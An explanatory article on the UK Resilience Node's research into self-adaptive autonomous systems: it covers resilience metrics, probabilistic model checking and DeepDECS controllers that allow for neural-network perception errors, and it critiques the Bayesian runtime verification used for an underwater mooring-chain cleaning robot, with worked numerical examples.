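# The UKRI Resilience Node's research on autonomous systems that adapt to disruption

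## What was the Resilience Node, and what did it mean by resilience?

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience (the Resilience Node) was a British research project on autonomous systems that keep meeting their requirements when conditions change or parts fail. Its funder used "autonomous system" to mean any technology, from software to robots, that makes its own decisions, with varying degrees of human control. Radu Calinescu, a computer scientist at the University of York, led the project. York's partners were the universities of Sheffield, Lancaster and Southampton and the Open University. The project was also called REASON, for REsilient Autonomous SOcio-cyber-physical ageNts.

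### Funding and partners

The node's money came from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, a £33 million investment by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* says society will benefit from such systems only if people trust them, which requires the systems to work reliably and behave appropriately within a legal, ethical and social context. The programme paid for a central hub, which King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) puts at £11.7 million, and for research projects that UKRI called nodes. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* says the call for bids offered about £3 million for each of seven topics: trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. Bidders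 were expected to work across disciplines, on the grounds that technical advances alone would not lead society to adopt these systems. UKRI's launch announcement lists six nodes, none of them for responsibility.

The University of York announced the award on 19 October 2020 in *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020). The node would receive over £3 million, start on 1 November 2020 and support 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers. The call offered about 42 months of funding, which would have lasted until around the end of April 2024 unless it was extended. The node's papers acknowledge grant EP/V026747/1, while the University of Southampton lists REASON under EP/V005332/1. The aims and the five partners are the same, so both numbers refer to the same project.

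Each university contributed different expertise. At York, Ana Cavalcanti worked with Calinescu on notations for resilience requirements, which had to be both usable and formal, according to RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems*. Sanja Dogramadzi's group at Sheffield had experience in analysing and designing safe interactions between machines and people, and planned demonstrators with the university's Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre. Mark Levine, a social psychologist at Lancaster, studied social identity and how robots affect relations between groups of people. Levine's task was to find the social and cultural rules that a system must follow, so that engineers could write them down as requirements. Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University contributed experience in adaptive systems and in requirements engineering, the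 discipline of working out what a system has to do. Neville Stanton of Southampton brought human factors research, which studies how people interact with systems and with one another. Southampton's project page, *REsilient Autonomous SOcio-cyber-physical ageNts (REASON)*, names Katie Plant as lead researcher. The team also included lawyers and philosophers.

### The plan

The Node planned to produce a toolbox of notations and mathematical models, methods that make a system more resilient, and guidance for developing, deploying and assuring such systems. According to the project's own description, TAS Node in Resilience's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience*, researchers would capture the technical and social sides of a system's surroundings in a mathematical model. The system would then use the model to determine which actions are feasible, which of those meet its technical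 requirements, and which of those also respect the relevant social, legal, ethical, empathy and cultural rules (SLEEC rules). If it could not cope alone, it would share knowledge with other machines and people, or ask an expert for help.

This plan depends heavily on its model. If the model omits a way a corridor can become blocked, or a reason a patient might refuse help, no amount of calculation will supply it.

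The team planned to make individual systems more resilient first, and then to work on systems of systems, in which several separately built systems together provide one service. York's announcement gives the example of a patient who is treated by a first responder in an emergency, admitted to hospital, cared for and discharged, and then needs long-term care at home. Each university was to have a testbed, in domains that included health and social care, emergency response and journeys that combine several kinds of transport. The timetable for the programme's closing events, in TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists Calinescu and colleagues from York and its local hospital trust presenting DAISY, a diagnostic AI system for robot-assisted triage in emergency departments. DAISY covers only a small part of the care described in York's example.

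### Five abilities

The node described resilience with five verbs. It complained that existing systems could not "avoid, withstand, recover from, adapt, and evolve to handle" uncertainty, change, faults, failure and adversity. The description does not define the verbs, but a hospital cleaning robot shows how they might differ. The robot avoids a disruption if it sees a crowded ward ahead and goes elsewhere first. It withstands one if a wheel sensor fails and a second sensor covers for it. It recovers if it gets stuck, frees itself and resumes its round. It adapts if it changes its speed or route because the floor has become slippery, and it evolves if that experience leaves it better prepared for slippery floors in general.

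To count as resilient in the node's sense, a system also had to meet its technical requirements without breaking SLEEC rules, and supply convincing evidence that it did both. A robot that catches up on a delayed round by entering a room while a patient is undressing has restored its service, but it is not resilient by this definition. The project called this wider quality "socio-technical resilience".

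The list works well as a statement of ambition, but as a definition it gives no way to tell whether one system is more resilient than another, or by how much. Calinescu returned to the problem in spring 2024 as one of three organisers of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar report, *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024), broadly describes resilience as a system's ability to absorb disturbances and unexpected events while maintaining its essential properties. It distinguishes this from antifragility, which one working group defined as a system's ability to improve its own resilience while it operates.

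In the node's list, "withstand" and "recover" plainly describe resilience, while "evolve" belongs, at least in part, with antifragility. Antifragility does not guarantee resilience. A robot that needs an hour to recover from a blocked corridor in March and fifty minutes in April has improved, but it may still be too slow to be useful on the ward.

Another working group sketched how antifragility might come about. An ordinary adaptive system has a controller that handles some range of disturbances by moving the system among some range of states. If a disturbance falls outside that range, the controller may be unable to handle it. An antifragile system has a second controller above the first, which searches a wider space of possibilities for a replacement controller that can. The group observed that this kind of resilience competes with performance. For example, a tightly synchronised railway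 carries more traffic but tolerates fewer delays than one with a looser timetable.

To measure resilience, the participants used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired value. Their running example was a robot that attends to patients in an emergency department's waiting room, and the quantity to protect was the number of patients served per hour. Settling time is how long this rate takes to return to its normal level after a disturbance and stay near it. Overshoot is how far the rate swings past that level before it settles. Because the group also cared about the worst cases, they added a minimum acceptable rate and measured both the time spent below it and the area between the minimum and the curve of the rate over time. In an invented example, the minimum is eight patients an hour and a fault holds the robot at five an hour for twenty minutes. The time below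 the minimum is twenty minutes, and the area is three patients an hour times a third of an hour, which means the robot served one patient fewer than the minimum required.

Resilience over a month could then be calculated as a weighted sum of such measures over all the month's disturbances, and antifragility as the change in that sum from one month to the next. The group likened antifragility to the first derivative of resilience. But the weights are a matter of choice, and a month of easy disturbances would look like improvement. The group recognized part of this problem and asked for periods long enough to contain a statistically meaningful set of disruptions.

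A third group took safety into account. In its baseline case, a resilient system stays within its risk limit while its usefulness drops to zero. A cleaning robot can do this by switching itself off, but a vehicle in moving traffic cannot, because doing nothing there is dangerous. Any measure of resilience therefore has to track both risk and usefulness.

The seminar ended on 3 May 2024, within days of the node's nominal end, and settled none of this. Burton and colleagues list agreed definitions and formal metrics first among the work still to do, followed by engineering methods and the legal and ethical implications. After three and a half years of research, the field therefore had no common scale for measuring the results. The node's technical methods use a narrower and much better defined standard. They set requirements with numerical bounds and calculate whether the system still meets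 them.

### The adaptation loop

A self-adaptive system has a managed part that does the job, such as driving and scrubbing, and a managing part that monitors the managed part and changes its settings. The managing part usually follows the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge).

In the cleaning robot, the monitor step collects data, such as the outcome of every attempt to clean a surface. The analyse step uses the data to work out whether the robot still meets its requirements. If it does not, or soon will not, the plan step looks for a different configuration that would meet them, and the execute step applies it. The four steps repeat in a loop, and all of them read from and write to a shared store of knowledge, which holds the requirements, the latest measurements and a model of how the robot behaves.

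The design does not specify how to do the analysis. A simple system might compare a sensor reading with a fixed limit. That is not enough when the requirement concerns the outcome of a whole task, including any retries and accidents, so the node's researchers used probabilistic model checking for these cases.

### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system to compute how likely the system is to behave in a specified way. The earliest algorithms date from the 1980s, when the main aim was to prove that programs that make random choices were correct. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace its spread to communication networks, security, biology, safety-critical equipment and robots. Typical requirements are that the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02, or that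 the mean time to failure is at least 200 hours. Engineers write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and a program such as PRISM or Storm checks them against the model.

The simplest such model is a Markov chain. It consists of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the others, and assumes these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. Time passes in steps in a discrete-time chain, while a continuous-time chain replaces the probabilities with rates, which suits questions about how long things take.

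Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital robot is cleaning a surface. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, fails harmlessly with probability 0.08, in which case the robot tries again, and damages the surface with probability 0.02, which ends the task. The hospital requires that the robot eventually succeed with probability at least 0.95. In model-checker notation, this is P≥0.95 [F clean], where F means "at some point in the future".

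Let x be the probability of eventual success. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails harmlessly and the robot is back where it started, with the same chance x as before. So

x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.90/0.92 = 0.978.

The robot meets the requirement. If the brush wears down so that success falls to 0.87 and damage rises to 0.05, while harmless failure stays at 0.08, the same calculation gives 0.87/0.92 = 0.946. This is just below the requirement, so the robot must adapt.

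A monitor that only counted attempts would have missed the change, because the average number of attempts per surface is 1/0.92, or about 1.09, in both cases. Suppose the planner also has a slower cleaning mode, with probabilities of 0.85 for success, 0.13 for harmless failure and 0.02 for damage. The probability of eventual success in that mode is 0.85/0.87, or about 0.977, which meets the requirement again, but the average rises to about 1.15 attempts per surface.

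The robot does not have to repeat the whole calculation each time. If *s* is the probability of success and *d* is the probability of damage, the answer is always s/(s + d). A Markov chain that contains variables like these is called a parametric Markov chain. Engineers can derive the formula before the robot starts work, so the robot only has to insert its latest measurements. In this example, the formula means that success must be at least nineteen times as likely as damage.

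Robots also make choices, and engineers usually model these with a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a set of available actions in each state. The software can then search for decision rules that meet the requirements, a task called controller synthesis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find a clear shift in recent years from checking finished designs to synthesising controllers, especially in robotics.

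The arithmetic is exact, but the probabilities used in it seldom are, and there are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty would remain even if the robot's chance of success were known to be exactly 0.90, because nobody could say whether the next attempt would succeed. The Markov chain is designed to represent this kind. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce, such as doubt about whether the probability is really 0.90.

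Epistemic uncertainty can determine whether the robot is judged to meet its requirement. Suppose it has damaged two surfaces in 100 attempts. The best estimate of the damage probability is 0.02, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.07. At the upper end, with the probability of harmless failure still at 0.08, the probability of eventual success is only 0.85/0.92 = 0.924, and the robot fails its requirement. With 200 damaged surfaces in 10,000 attempts, the interval shrinks to between roughly 0.017 and 0.023, and the robot passes at either end. But a hospital would not want 200 surfaces damaged to get a more precise estimate. Newer kinds of Markov model therefore use a range for each probability instead of a single number.

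When a robot must adapt while it works, the hard part is often getting accurate enough probabilities in time. The node's researchers used different sources for these probabilities. DeepDECS, their method for systems that perceive the world through a neural network, estimates them from the mistakes the network makes in testing, while verification during a mission uses the robot's latest observations.

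## How can a controller allow for the mistakes of a neural network?

Many robots and vehicles perceive their surroundings with a deep neural network, a program that has learned from examples to sort sensor readings into classes such as "on a collision course" and "clear". No such network is always right. DeepDECS, short for Deep-learning aware Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis, measures how often the network makes mistakes, then searches for a controller that meets the system's requirements despite these mistakes.

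*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) explains the method through a robot that carries goods across a warehouse from one waypoint to the next. Another moving machine may cross its path. At each waypoint, the network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, using the other machine's relative position, speed, angle and rate of turn. The controller then decides whether the robot goes or waits. Collisions cause damage and delay but no catastrophe, so the robot must complete its trip without one with probability at least 0.9. Within that limit, the designers want the best trade-off between safety and speed.

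The Resilience Node was one of three funders. The team behind Safe-SCAD, a project on drivers who share control with an automated car, developed the method, according to the University of York's *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems*.

### Stage 1: count the errors

A neural network is more reliable on some inputs than on others, and engineers can often tell which inputs those are without knowing the right answer. DeepDECS does this with quick checks that run on every prediction, both in testing and in operation. The team tried two such checks.

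The confidence check uses the probability that the network assigns to each class. These probabilities are usually a poor guide to how often the network is right, so the team first calibrated them. The check passes if the highest calibrated probability is at least 0.8. The robustness check passes if no change to the input within a distance of 0.05 would alter the predicted class, where the robot's inputs are mostly scaled to run from −1 to 1. A prediction can pass either check and still be wrong, but DeepDECS only needs the results to give some information about whether the prediction is correct.

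The engineers run the network on test data with known answers and split the data by check results, so *n* checks give 2ⁿ groups. For each group they fill in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many inputs of each true class the network assigned to each class. The results for the robot's 49,000 test samples, using only the confidence check, are shown below with shares of the row total in brackets.

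| True situation | Predicts collision, check passed | Predicts clear, check passed | Predicts collision, check failed | Predicts clear, check failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 (0.41) | 180 (0.03) | 2,786 (0.50) | 353 (0.06) | 5,621 |
| Clear | 1,266 (0.03) | 25,095 (0.58) | 8,447 (0.19) | 8,571 (0.20) | 43,379 |

Predictions that passed the check were right about 95 per cent of the time, and those that failed it were right about 56 per cent of the time. When the way was clear but the prediction failed the check, the network did no better than chance.

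The source of the 49,000 samples is unclear. Calinescu and colleagues say the example uses actual values from their evaluation, but they describe the evaluation's test set as a fifth of 20,000 simulated cases, which is 4,000.

### Stage 2: put the errors into the model

The engineers also need a parametric Markov chain of the robot, written as if perception were perfect. In this chain, another machine is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. A software tool then adds the network to the chain. Wherever the original chain moves to a true situation, the new one moves to a combination of the true situation, the network's prediction and the check result. The controller may use only the prediction and the check result.

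The paper's formula (11) calculates the probabilities for this step by dividing each count by the number of test inputs of the same true class, whether or not they passed the check. The probability that the network recognises a collision course and the check confirms it is therefore 2,302/5,621 = 0.41.

The worked example printed in the paper has 0.93 instead, because it divides by the 2,482 collision cases that passed the check. This is the probability that the network is right when the robot is on a collision course and the check has passed. The Markov chain needs the probability, for a robot on a collision course, that the check passes and the network is right. The probabilities of the four outcomes for a collision course must add up to 1, and with the formula they do (0.41 + 0.03 + 0.50 + 0.06), but the printed values add up to 2. Multiplying 0.93 by the chance of passing gives the correct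 value (0.93 × 2,482/5,621 = 0.41). The software tool takes the raw counts, so the slip in the example may not have affected the results.

With the formula's values, if another machine is nearby and the network predicts a collision, the robot really is on a collision course 82 per cent of the time when the check passes, but only 46 per cent when it fails. If the network predicts a clear path instead, the robot is on a collision course 2 per cent of the time after a pass and 10 per cent after a failure, a difference that a controller without the check can't take into account.

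### Stage 3: search for controllers

The robot's controller has a set probability of waiting for each combination of prediction and check result. The team varied each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers when there is one check. They used the model checker PRISM to calculate each controller's probability of avoiding a collision and its expected travel time. The team discarded controllers whose probability of avoiding a collision was below 0.9 and kept the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other controller beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. The designers can then choose from this set, called the Pareto front.

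A hand calculation shows how much the check can be worth. Take a cautious controller that goes only if there is no other machine nearby, or if the network predicts a clear path and the check passes. At each look, the robot drives into a collision with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.0064, and leaves safely with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.579 = 0.547. Otherwise it waits and looks again. The probability of getting away safely is therefore

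0.547/(0.547 + 0.0064) = 0.988.

Without the check, a robot that waits whenever the network predicts a collision reaches only 0.972. To reach 0.988, it must also wait after about 83 per cent of the network's "clear" predictions, chosen at random. In the paper's model, the trip takes about 10 time units and each wait takes 5, so the average time is about 14 units with the check and 23 without it.

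The model covers only one leg, from one waypoint to the next. A robot that just meets the 0.9 requirement on each leg would complete ten legs without a collision only about 35 per cent of the time. Making the whole journey safe therefore requires a much higher bound for each leg.

### The theorems

The proofs use the fact that a controller that sees only predictions and check results behaves exactly like one that sees the truth but acts partly at random. For example, the cautious robot above waits on 97 per cent of collision courses and 42 per cent of clear ones. A robot with perfect perception that waited at random with those probabilities would be just as safe and have the same travel time.

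It follows directly that some controller with perfect perception can achieve whatever a controller that uses the network can (Theorem 2). This is useful early in a project, because if no controller with perfect perception can meet the requirements, there is no point in looking for one that uses the network.

By Theorem 3, the reverse fails whenever two different true situations can produce the same prediction and the same check result. In the table, "clear, check passed" occurs 180 times on a collision course. A controller that always waits on a collision course must therefore always wait after that result, so it also waits on most clear paths. A robot with perfect perception does not have this problem, and the team proved that it can meet infinitely many sets of requirements that the network-based robot cannot.

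According to Theorem 4, adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because the new controller can ignore the extra result. Even a check that is usually wrong can help, since the controller can assume the opposite of its result. But the theorem assumes that the error rates are known exactly. In practice, every extra check splits the same test data into smaller groups, which makes the estimated rates less certain. It also enlarges the space that the software has to search.

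### Two simulated evaluations

For the robot, the team generated 10,000 collision cases and 10,000 collision-free cases in a two-dimensional physics simulator and trained the network on 80 per cent of them. They compared controllers built with neither check, with each check alone and with both. They also built a baseline by assuming that the network was always right.

The second system monitors a driver's attention in a car with Level 3 automation, meaning that the car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over. Its network, which came from an existing driving-simulator study, classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from data such as eye movement, heart rate and steering angle. The team kept 25 per cent of that study's data for testing. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts.

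The requirements are that, over a 45-minute trip, the risk score stays within 100 and the nuisance score within 6,000, and that both are as low as possible. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the scoring. The system assesses the driver every four seconds and adds one risk point if the driver is semi-attentive and four if inattentive. The limit of 100 allows about 100 seconds of inattention if the driver is otherwise fully attentive. Alerts add more nuisance points when the driver is already attentive, with all three together adding 20 points then and 6 otherwise.

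This system has 262,144 possible controllers with one check and up to about 69 billion with two. The team therefore used EvoChecker, a program that applies a genetic algorithm to improve a population of candidate controllers. It finds good approximations to the Pareto front but is not guaranteed to find the front itself.

The earlier version also gives the average distance between each Pareto front and the front for perfect perception, where smaller is better. Its robot experiment used a smaller dataset and a weaker safety requirement of 0.75, so its robot figures may differ somewhat from those behind the 2024 paper.

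| Checks used | Robot | Driver attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

Most of the gain comes from the first check, and which check is better depends on the system. Only two of the trade-offs the baseline predicted for the robot met the 0.9 requirement, and none of those for the driver met both limits. Worse, the controllers did not perform as the baseline predicted.

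The method needed only modest computation. Finding the robot's controllers took under an hour on a laptop, and finding those for the driver system took five hours on five processors. In operation, checking one prediction took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds, while the United Nations regulation that inspired the driver system allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

According to the earlier version, Calinescu and colleagues also ran the robot's controllers in the simulator. The observed safety and travel time came steadily closer to the model's predictions as journeys lengthened from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 waypoints. This is good evidence that the calculations are right, but weak evidence about real warehouses, because the same simulator had supplied the training and test data. *DeepDECS*, by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, links to a tutorial and to the public data,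 models and software, so others can repeat the work.

### When the guarantee fails

DeepDECS guarantees that its controllers meet the requirements *in the model*. Whether a real robot meets them depends on how well the model fits reality, and other researchers have since worked on several ways in which it may not fit.

The test data have to represent the system's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and then used in snow. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) examines TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones. Testing it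 on an even mixture of the two would give an accuracy of about 73 per cent, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

Their remedy is to build a separate confusion matrix, and so a separate Markov chain, for each condition. They then join the chains in sequence, so the aircraft's likely positions at the end of a bright stretch become its starting positions in the dark. They can also bound the probability of an error when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. But an expert has to list the conditions and collect data for each, and a condition missing from the list, such as snow, remains a problem. None of these authors is from York, though two, Ravi Mangal and Corina Păsăreanu, were also authors of DeepDECS.

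DeepDECS also assumes that the network does not learn in use. If engineers retrain it, the old error rates no longer apply. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) presents SADeepDECS, which automates both the retraining and the controller update. A monitor checks the latest 1,000 inputs at regular intervals. If accuracy has fallen below 90 per cent, or the robot is breaking its safety or time requirement, a second copy of the software retrains the network, measures its errors again and finds a new controller. The first copy keeps the robot running in the meantime.

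Fan and Lin, who work at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, outside the node's five universities, tested this on a version of the same robot problem. They deliberately trained the first network on a tiny part of the input range. Over about 150,000 simulated steps with inputs from the whole range, the robot avoided collisions 90.5 per cent of the time with repairs and 78.6 per cent without. Without repairs, the network did worse than random guessing, which achieved 81.2 per cent.

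The repaired system met its 90 per cent requirement only on average, and it had no guarantee between a change in conditions and the next repair. The monitor also needs data on which predictions were wrong. A simulator can supply this, but when a real robot waits, there may never be evidence of whether it would have collided if it had moved.

DeepDECS treats the network's errors as aleatory uncertainty because a fixed network will go on making them, but it estimates their rates from a finite sample. With 49,000 samples this matters little, since the 0.032 in the calculation above could plausibly be anything from about 0.027 to 0.037. A bigger worry is that one rate has to cover very different cases. For example, a network may recognise an obstacle easily at ten metres but hardly ever at fifty.

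Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, divide the data into bins, for example by distance, and give each bin a range of probabilities. This range is a confidence interval, widened to allow for changes within the bin. The model checker then returns a range for the safety of the whole system. If the widening is large enough, this range contains the true value with high probability.

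They tested the idea on automatic braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car approached an obstacle from 50 metres at 20 metres per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Their ranges were consistent with this crash rate for every bin width they tried. A model with single error rates, the kind that DeepDECS uses, never gave a range that contained the true value. The drawback is that wide bins produce very wide ranges. The researchers are from the universities of Pennsylvania and Florida, not the node.

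Even with smaller bins, the robot's model assumes that each new look gives the network an independent chance of being right, as does the hand calculation above. But a network that misreads a particular object will probably misread it again five seconds later. If so, waiting and looking again improves safety less than the model predicts.

The node's researchers have since tried an approach that does not need error rates to choose safe actions. Calinescu and three other York researchers, including Calum Imrie, who also worked on DeepDECS, co-wrote the paper that describes it, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025). The paper's neural network outputs a set of possible situations instead of a single best guess. A statistical method called conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true situation with a chosen probability,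 such as 95 per cent. A "shield" then permits an action only if it is acceptably safe in every situation in the set.

The team simulated the taxiing task with a small wheeled robot and 5,500 camera images. Compared with a shield that used the network's best guess, the new one generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. But a more cautious setting produces larger sets, and sometimes no action is safe for every member, so the robot gets stuck. At 95 per cent this was rare enough that the robot completed more runs than with the ordinary shield, but at 99 per cent and above it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

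The theory is also unfinished. Scarbro and colleagues proved a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck. Even then the bound is loose, allowing a failure probability of up to 96 per cent over 30 steps at the strictest setting they tested. They have no such proof yet for imperfect perception, partly because the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore what its camera records, so the images used to calibrate the network no longer match those it processes in operation.

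## How can a robot check and change its plan during a mission?

DeepDECS searches for a controller before the robot sets out. On a long mission, the robot also has to check its plan as it goes, because parts wear, batteries drain and tasks turn out harder than expected. Runtime verification uses current data to check whether a system meets its requirements while it operates. The node's researchers had an architecture for this from earlier work.

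Radu Calinescu, Danny Weyns and colleagues presented that architecture, ENTRUST, in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), three years before the node began. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for its intended use. Engineers normally finish it before the system enters service, but a case written for one configuration does not cover the next. Engineers using ENTRUST leave gaps in the case wherever the evidence depends on the configuration. When the MAPE-K loop selects a new configuration, the model checker's results fill those gaps, so the assurance case changes with the software. The team built prototypes for ocean monitoring and currency trading.

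This evidence depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the model. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) that such methods usually need one exact value for every uncertain rate. The calculation can magnify small errors in these values and lead a robot to adopt a bad plan. Their framework uses ranges instead, to allow for epistemic uncertainty. The node was one of the paper's four funders, and Calinescu is a co-author.

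### From observations to a new plan

The framework's test case is an underwater vehicle that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines to the sea bed. When marine growth hides a chain's condition, the vehicle cleans the chain with a high-pressure water jet, according to the project page, *Robotic Mission*. A cleaning attempt may succeed, fail harmlessly, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the vehicle. Each outcome has a rate, the average number of times it happens per unit of time.

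At every cleaning attempt, the vehicle uses its observations so far to estimate a range for each unknown rate. It puts these ranges into a continuous-time Markov chain, forming an interval Markov model. A model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probability of damage and the lowest and highest energy use for each plan. The vehicle rejects any plan that could break a requirement somewhere in these ranges and adopts the best remaining plan.

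Harmless failures happen often enough to count. For regular events like these, the framework estimates the rate as

(t₀ × r₀ + n)/(t₀ + t).

Here r₀ is the rate experts expected before the mission, and t₀ is the length of observation they think that estimate is worth. n is the number of failures the vehicle has recorded, and t is the time it has spent cleaning. Because experts may disagree, the framework accepts a range for both r₀ and t₀.

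Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts put r₀ between 0.0163 and 0.0179 failures per minute and t₀ between 10 and 20 minutes. The vehicle then fails twice in 50 minutes, an observed rate of 0.04 per minute. The lowest estimate uses the lowest r₀ and the highest t₀, which gives the experts' rate more weight: (20 × 0.0163 + 2)/70 = 0.033. The highest estimate uses the highest r₀ and the lowest t₀: (10 × 0.0179 + 2)/60 = 0.036.

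This range is very narrow for so little data. For two failures in 50 minutes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.005 to 0.14. The framework's range covers disagreement about what to expect, but leaves out most of the uncertainty from seeing only two failures. Zhao and colleagues' claim that their ranges capture the uncertainty in the rates is too strong when a mission is short.

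In the researchers' own tests, when the experts' range contained the true rate, the estimates approached it as the mission went on. When the range did not contain the true rate and the experts were confident, the vehicle needed many more observations to correct the error. The formula also assumes a constant rate, so the vehicle needs a separate method to detect a change during the mission and reset the estimate.

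The rates of catastrophic damage and of success at a particular chain need a different estimator. Damage ends the mission and success ends the task, so when the vehicle needs either rate, the event has not yet happened and the event count n is zero. The formula then gives t₀ × r₀/(t₀ + t), which doubles if the experts double their estimate r₀.

For these one-off events, experts give a few bounds, such as a 90 per cent probability that the damage rate is at most 0.001 per hour, rather than a full probability distribution for the rate (a "prior"). Infinitely many distributions fit such bounds. Zhao and colleagues proved that the lowest and highest estimates come from distributions that put all their probability on a few points, so a computer can find both estimates by searching over a few numbers.

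Time without damage still counts as evidence, because long periods without damage are unlikely if the damage rate is high. At a rate of 0.05 per hour, the chance of 100 hours without damage is 0.7 per cent. With the 90 per cent bound above, the paper's quick formula gives an upper limit of 0.0051 per hour after 10 hours without damage, 0.0015 after 100 and 0.0011 after 1,000, where it stops falling. A full search would give a slightly lower limit, but never below 0.001, because the experts' statement allows the rate to be exactly 0.001.

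Zhao and colleagues' theorem bounds the average rate that each possible prior would give after the observations. It does not prove that the true rate lies within the estimated range, although they describe it that way. In the example, the experts allow a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is above 0.001, with no upper limit.

The danger with the success rate is that it may be too low. If the experts supply only one threshold, the lower limit on this rate is zero, so they need to supply at least two. Even then, the lower limit falls towards zero as the vehicle keeps cleaning without success.

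A hand calculation shows how this affects the choice of plan. If the vehicle keeps trying at a chain until it either succeeds or causes damage, the probability of damage is d/(c + d), where c is the rate of success and d is the rate of damage. Harmless failures use only time and energy. Suppose four dirty chains remain, and for each chain d is at most 0.005 per hour and c is at least 0.5 per hour. In the worst case, the probability of damage across all four is 0.039, which is within a limit of 0.05. Failed attempts at the present chain then reduce the lower bound on its c to 0.2 per hour. The worst case for all four rises to 0.053, so the vehicle has to give up one chain to stay within the limit.

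### The underwater mission

Zhao and colleagues simulated the mission with six chains arranged in a hexagon. The vehicle had to clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage to at most 5 per cent and its expected energy use within the energy it had left.

At chain 3, it had eight plans to check. All included cleaning chain 3, but they differed in which of the last three chains the vehicle would clean if necessary.

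| Attempt at chain 3 | Feasible plans | Plan chosen | Chains in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 1 | 4 | Failure |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 3 (at random from 2, 3 and 5) | 3 | Failure |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 5 | 3 | Success |

Each failure used energy and lowered the guaranteed rate of success, so fewer plans met the requirements. In another example, the vehicle had no feasible plan left by the fourth attempt and moved on to the next chain. The operator must later send another vehicle or a human crew to any skipped chain.

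The vehicle considers skipping the present chain only when every plan that includes it has failed the check. This halves the number of plans, but it can waste the risk allowance on a chain that is hard to clean. In the hand calculation above, the worst-case damage probability is 0.044 for cleaning the present chain and two others, but 0.029 for skipping it and cleaning the other three.

The energy requirement limits only average use, so a vehicle that only just meets it could still run out of energy on a mission that uses more than average. The paper also reports no comparison with a vehicle that uses single estimates instead of ranges, so the mission shows that the cycle works but not how many bad decisions the ranges prevent.

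### Making the checks faster

The journal version, *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (2024), reports how long the checks took over ten runs. The time grew exponentially with the number of chains left and varied little between runs. The model checker used almost all of this time, and estimating the rates and picking the best plan took a negligible share. The team considers the delays reasonable for this mission.

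The growth comes from the number of plans. With *k* chains left, the vehicle can include or skip each of the *k* − 1 later chains, which makes 2ᵏ⁻¹ plans. A mission with six chains therefore has 32 plans at the first chain and 8 at the third, while a mission with twenty has more than half a million at the first. The journal version instead gives 64 plans for the first chain and 32 for the second. These counts fit only if the vehicle also checks plans that skip the chain it has reached.

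Deriving a formula from a parametric Markov chain before the mission can save time. But for complicated models, the software may take hours to do this, or produce a formula so long that it is slow to use. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by splitting the model into fragments. The node and a second project, COVE, funded the work.

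A fragment is a group of states with a single entrance. The software derives a formula for the probability of leaving it by each exit, then replaces the group with one state that has the same exit probabilities. In the underwater mission, all the attempts at one chain could form a fragment that ends in success with probability c/(c + d) and in damage with probability d/(c + d). The software then analyses the much smaller model. This produces a set of short formulas, some of which use the results of others, instead of one very large formula.

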